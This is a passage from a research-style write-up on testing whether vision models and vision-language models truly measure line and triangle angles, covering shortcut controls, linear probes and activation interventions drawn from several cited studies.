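The last rule passes every check without measuring the line's tilt, because it relies on the position of the line's midpoint, which rotates with the picture. To detect this, the experimenter has to rotate the line around its own midpoint, which changes the tilt but not the midpoint's position.

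Rotating a finished picture by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees can also add new cues, as it did in Woehrer's photographs. Redrawing the line at the new angle avoids this.

When a model estimates the three angles of a triangle, its answers should add up to 180 degrees. If each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the sum has a standard deviation of 5.2 degrees, so a single triangle is weak evidence and the experimenter should average the sum over many. A model that overestimates every angle by 5 degrees would have an average sum of 195 degrees. But a model can pass this test without measuring all three angles. It could answer 60 degrees for every corner, or, if it is a VLM that knows the rule, calculate the third answer from the other two. Asking about each corner in a separate conversation prevents the calculation, but detecting the constant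 answer requires comparing the answers with the true angles.

None of the experiments described so far applied these three checks to angle estimates. The closest published work appears to be *When Geometry Aligns* (2026). It mirrors the activations inside ViTs and other networks instead of the input images, and leaves rotations for future work.

### Step 5: look inside the model

Watanabe et al. and Zhang et al. used linear probes to find the angle in the network's activations, but only changing the angle in those activations and observing the answer can show whether the network uses it.

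Observing the probe instead is not enough. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, fitted probes for distance from the camera to the activations $h$ of a ViT trained to classify photographs. Sanghavi then removed the direction $\hat w$ that each probe reads:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

When Sanghavi removed the depth probes' directions from the ViT's activations, the probes' errors rose by 49 to 165 percent, while removing random directions had much less effect. But a linear probe computes $w\cdot h + b$, and removing its direction makes the first term zero, so the probe outputs the constant $b$ for every part of the picture. The increase therefore measures how badly that constant fits. It doesn't show that the rest of the activations lack depth information, because testing that would require fitting a new probe after the removal. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment doesn't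 show whether the ViT uses depth to classify pictures.

The study does include a useful control, which is to run the probes on an untrained ViT. These probes still estimated distance with an average error of about 1.1 metres, compared with 0.9 for those on the trained ViT. Sanghavi attributes this to the position codes, which let a probe use height in the picture as a cue to distance. A probe for angle needs the same control, since position can predict angle too.

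Other researchers have changed a network's activations and recorded its decisions. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained a CLIP ViT to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded one object's colour or shape with the corresponding part from another picture. If this made a mismatched pair match, a network that used the information should change its answer from "different" to "same". The answer changed reliably when they replaced activations in the early layers, but not from layer 5 onwards, so the network used that information in the early layers.

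In a second task, the ViT had to classify whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, such as both pairs matching. From about layer 5 to the end, a probe could detect almost perfectly whether a pair matched. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably reversed the network's judgement of the pair only at layer 5. In later layers, changing this information no longer changed the answer, even though the probe could still detect it.

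An intervention can also confirm a shortcut and weaken it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that a ViT used graffiti as evidence for freight cars. Removing the features behind such misleading cues for seven object categories made the ViT better at distinguishing pictures of the object from pictures with only the misleading cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy barely changed. The ViT also had units that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered all angles, but the experiment did not remove these units.

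### Interventions on vision-language models

In VLMs, the result of an intervention depends on the layer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, changed spatial information in ten VLMs and found that this affected the answers only from the middle layers onwards. Sometimes the change made the target word more likely, but not the most likely. Recording only the model's answer would miss this effect.

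Information about an object may also be stored outside the patches that contain it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped strips of the encoded picture to test whether a model used the left-to-right order of coloured squares, and found that information about the order was spread across the background as well as the squares. Swapping only the patches that contain a line could therefore leave much of the information about its angle in place.

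A cruder method is to replace activations with their average over many pictures. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) did this where probes had worked well, and four VLMs became less accurate on the colours and shapes in diagrams. The drop suggests that the models used those activations, but an average is itself an unusual input and could lower accuracy for that reason. Swapping activations between two real pictures, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) did for dots in charts, tests a more specific prediction, that the answer will change to the one that fits the other picture.

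### Changing an angle

No study found so far has tried this kind of intervention on an angle that a model estimates from a picture. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed for angles and intervened on attention heads, but the angles came from written descriptions of turns.

The nearest example is a test on MolmoBot, a robot controller that turns camera pictures and instructions into movements. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) changed the wrist angle encoded inside it. For each degree the researchers added to the encoded angle, the commanded wrist movement shifted 0.33 degrees the other way. The controller was apparently correcting for a rotation that hadn't happened, so it used the angle. But that angle came from a sensor in the joint, not the camera.

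The robot experiment also shows why an angle is harder to edit than a yes-or-no property. The wrist's activations lay along a curve, so the change needed to turn the wrist further depended on its current angle, and adding one fixed vector would not have worked. If a model represents an undirected line with a doubled-angle code, turning the line from 30 to 40 degrees means rotating the code by 20 degrees, from (0.50, 0.87) to (0.17, 0.98).

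A researcher could raise the angle encoded in a line-angle model by 10 degrees and check whether the answer also rises by 10 degrees. Changing an unrelated direction by the same amount should have no effect, and neither should swapping in the code from another line at the same angle. If changing the encoded length also changes the answers, the model probably uses length. Even so, an edit can strengthen a signal that normally has too little influence to matter, as the shifts in Zou and Marttinen's depth experiment did, so the edits should stay within the range found in ordinary pictures.

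### What "geometric reasoning" can mean

In its weakest sense, geometric reasoning means measuring angles accurately. Step 2 tests this directly if the audit in step 1 shows that the labels are valid. The structure tensor, which is a fixed formula, passes this test on clean lines, though few people would say that it reasons.

In a stricter sense, a model uses the geometry only if changing irrelevant properties leaves its answer unchanged. Steps 2 to 4 test this for length, width, colour and position. Which changes are irrelevant depends on the question. For example, rotating a picture changes the orientation of each line but not the angle between two lines. The model must also be accurate, because one that always answers 45 degrees would give the same answer whatever changed.

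In the strictest sense, a model uses the geometry when it infers one quantity from others, such as the third angle of a triangle from the other two. Accurate measurements don't establish this. Nor does checking that the angles add up to 180 degrees, because three good measurements would too. A test with conflicting cues would be more informative. Suppose a triangle is marked "not to scale", with two corners labelled 50 and 60 degrees and the third drawn at 90 degrees. A model that infers the third angle should answer 70, and one that measures it should answer 90.

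Comparing two lines is a step between measuring them and drawing an inference. Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that this step can fail even when a network represents each object well. When they trained ViTs from scratch to compare pairs of objects, accuracy stayed near 50 percent. Extra training that encouraged separate codes for shape and colour raised accuracy only to 54 percent, but adding a second signal that encouraged the network to compare objects in stages raised it to 94 percent.

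Changing the line orientations that a model encodes could test whether it compares them to estimate an angle. Lines at 20 and 70 degrees are 50 degrees apart. Changing the second line's encoded orientation to 100 degrees should raise the model's answer to 80, while rotating both encoded orientations by 30 degrees should leave it at 50. A model that responded this way would be calculating the angle from the two orientations, regardless of the lines' length, width or colour.
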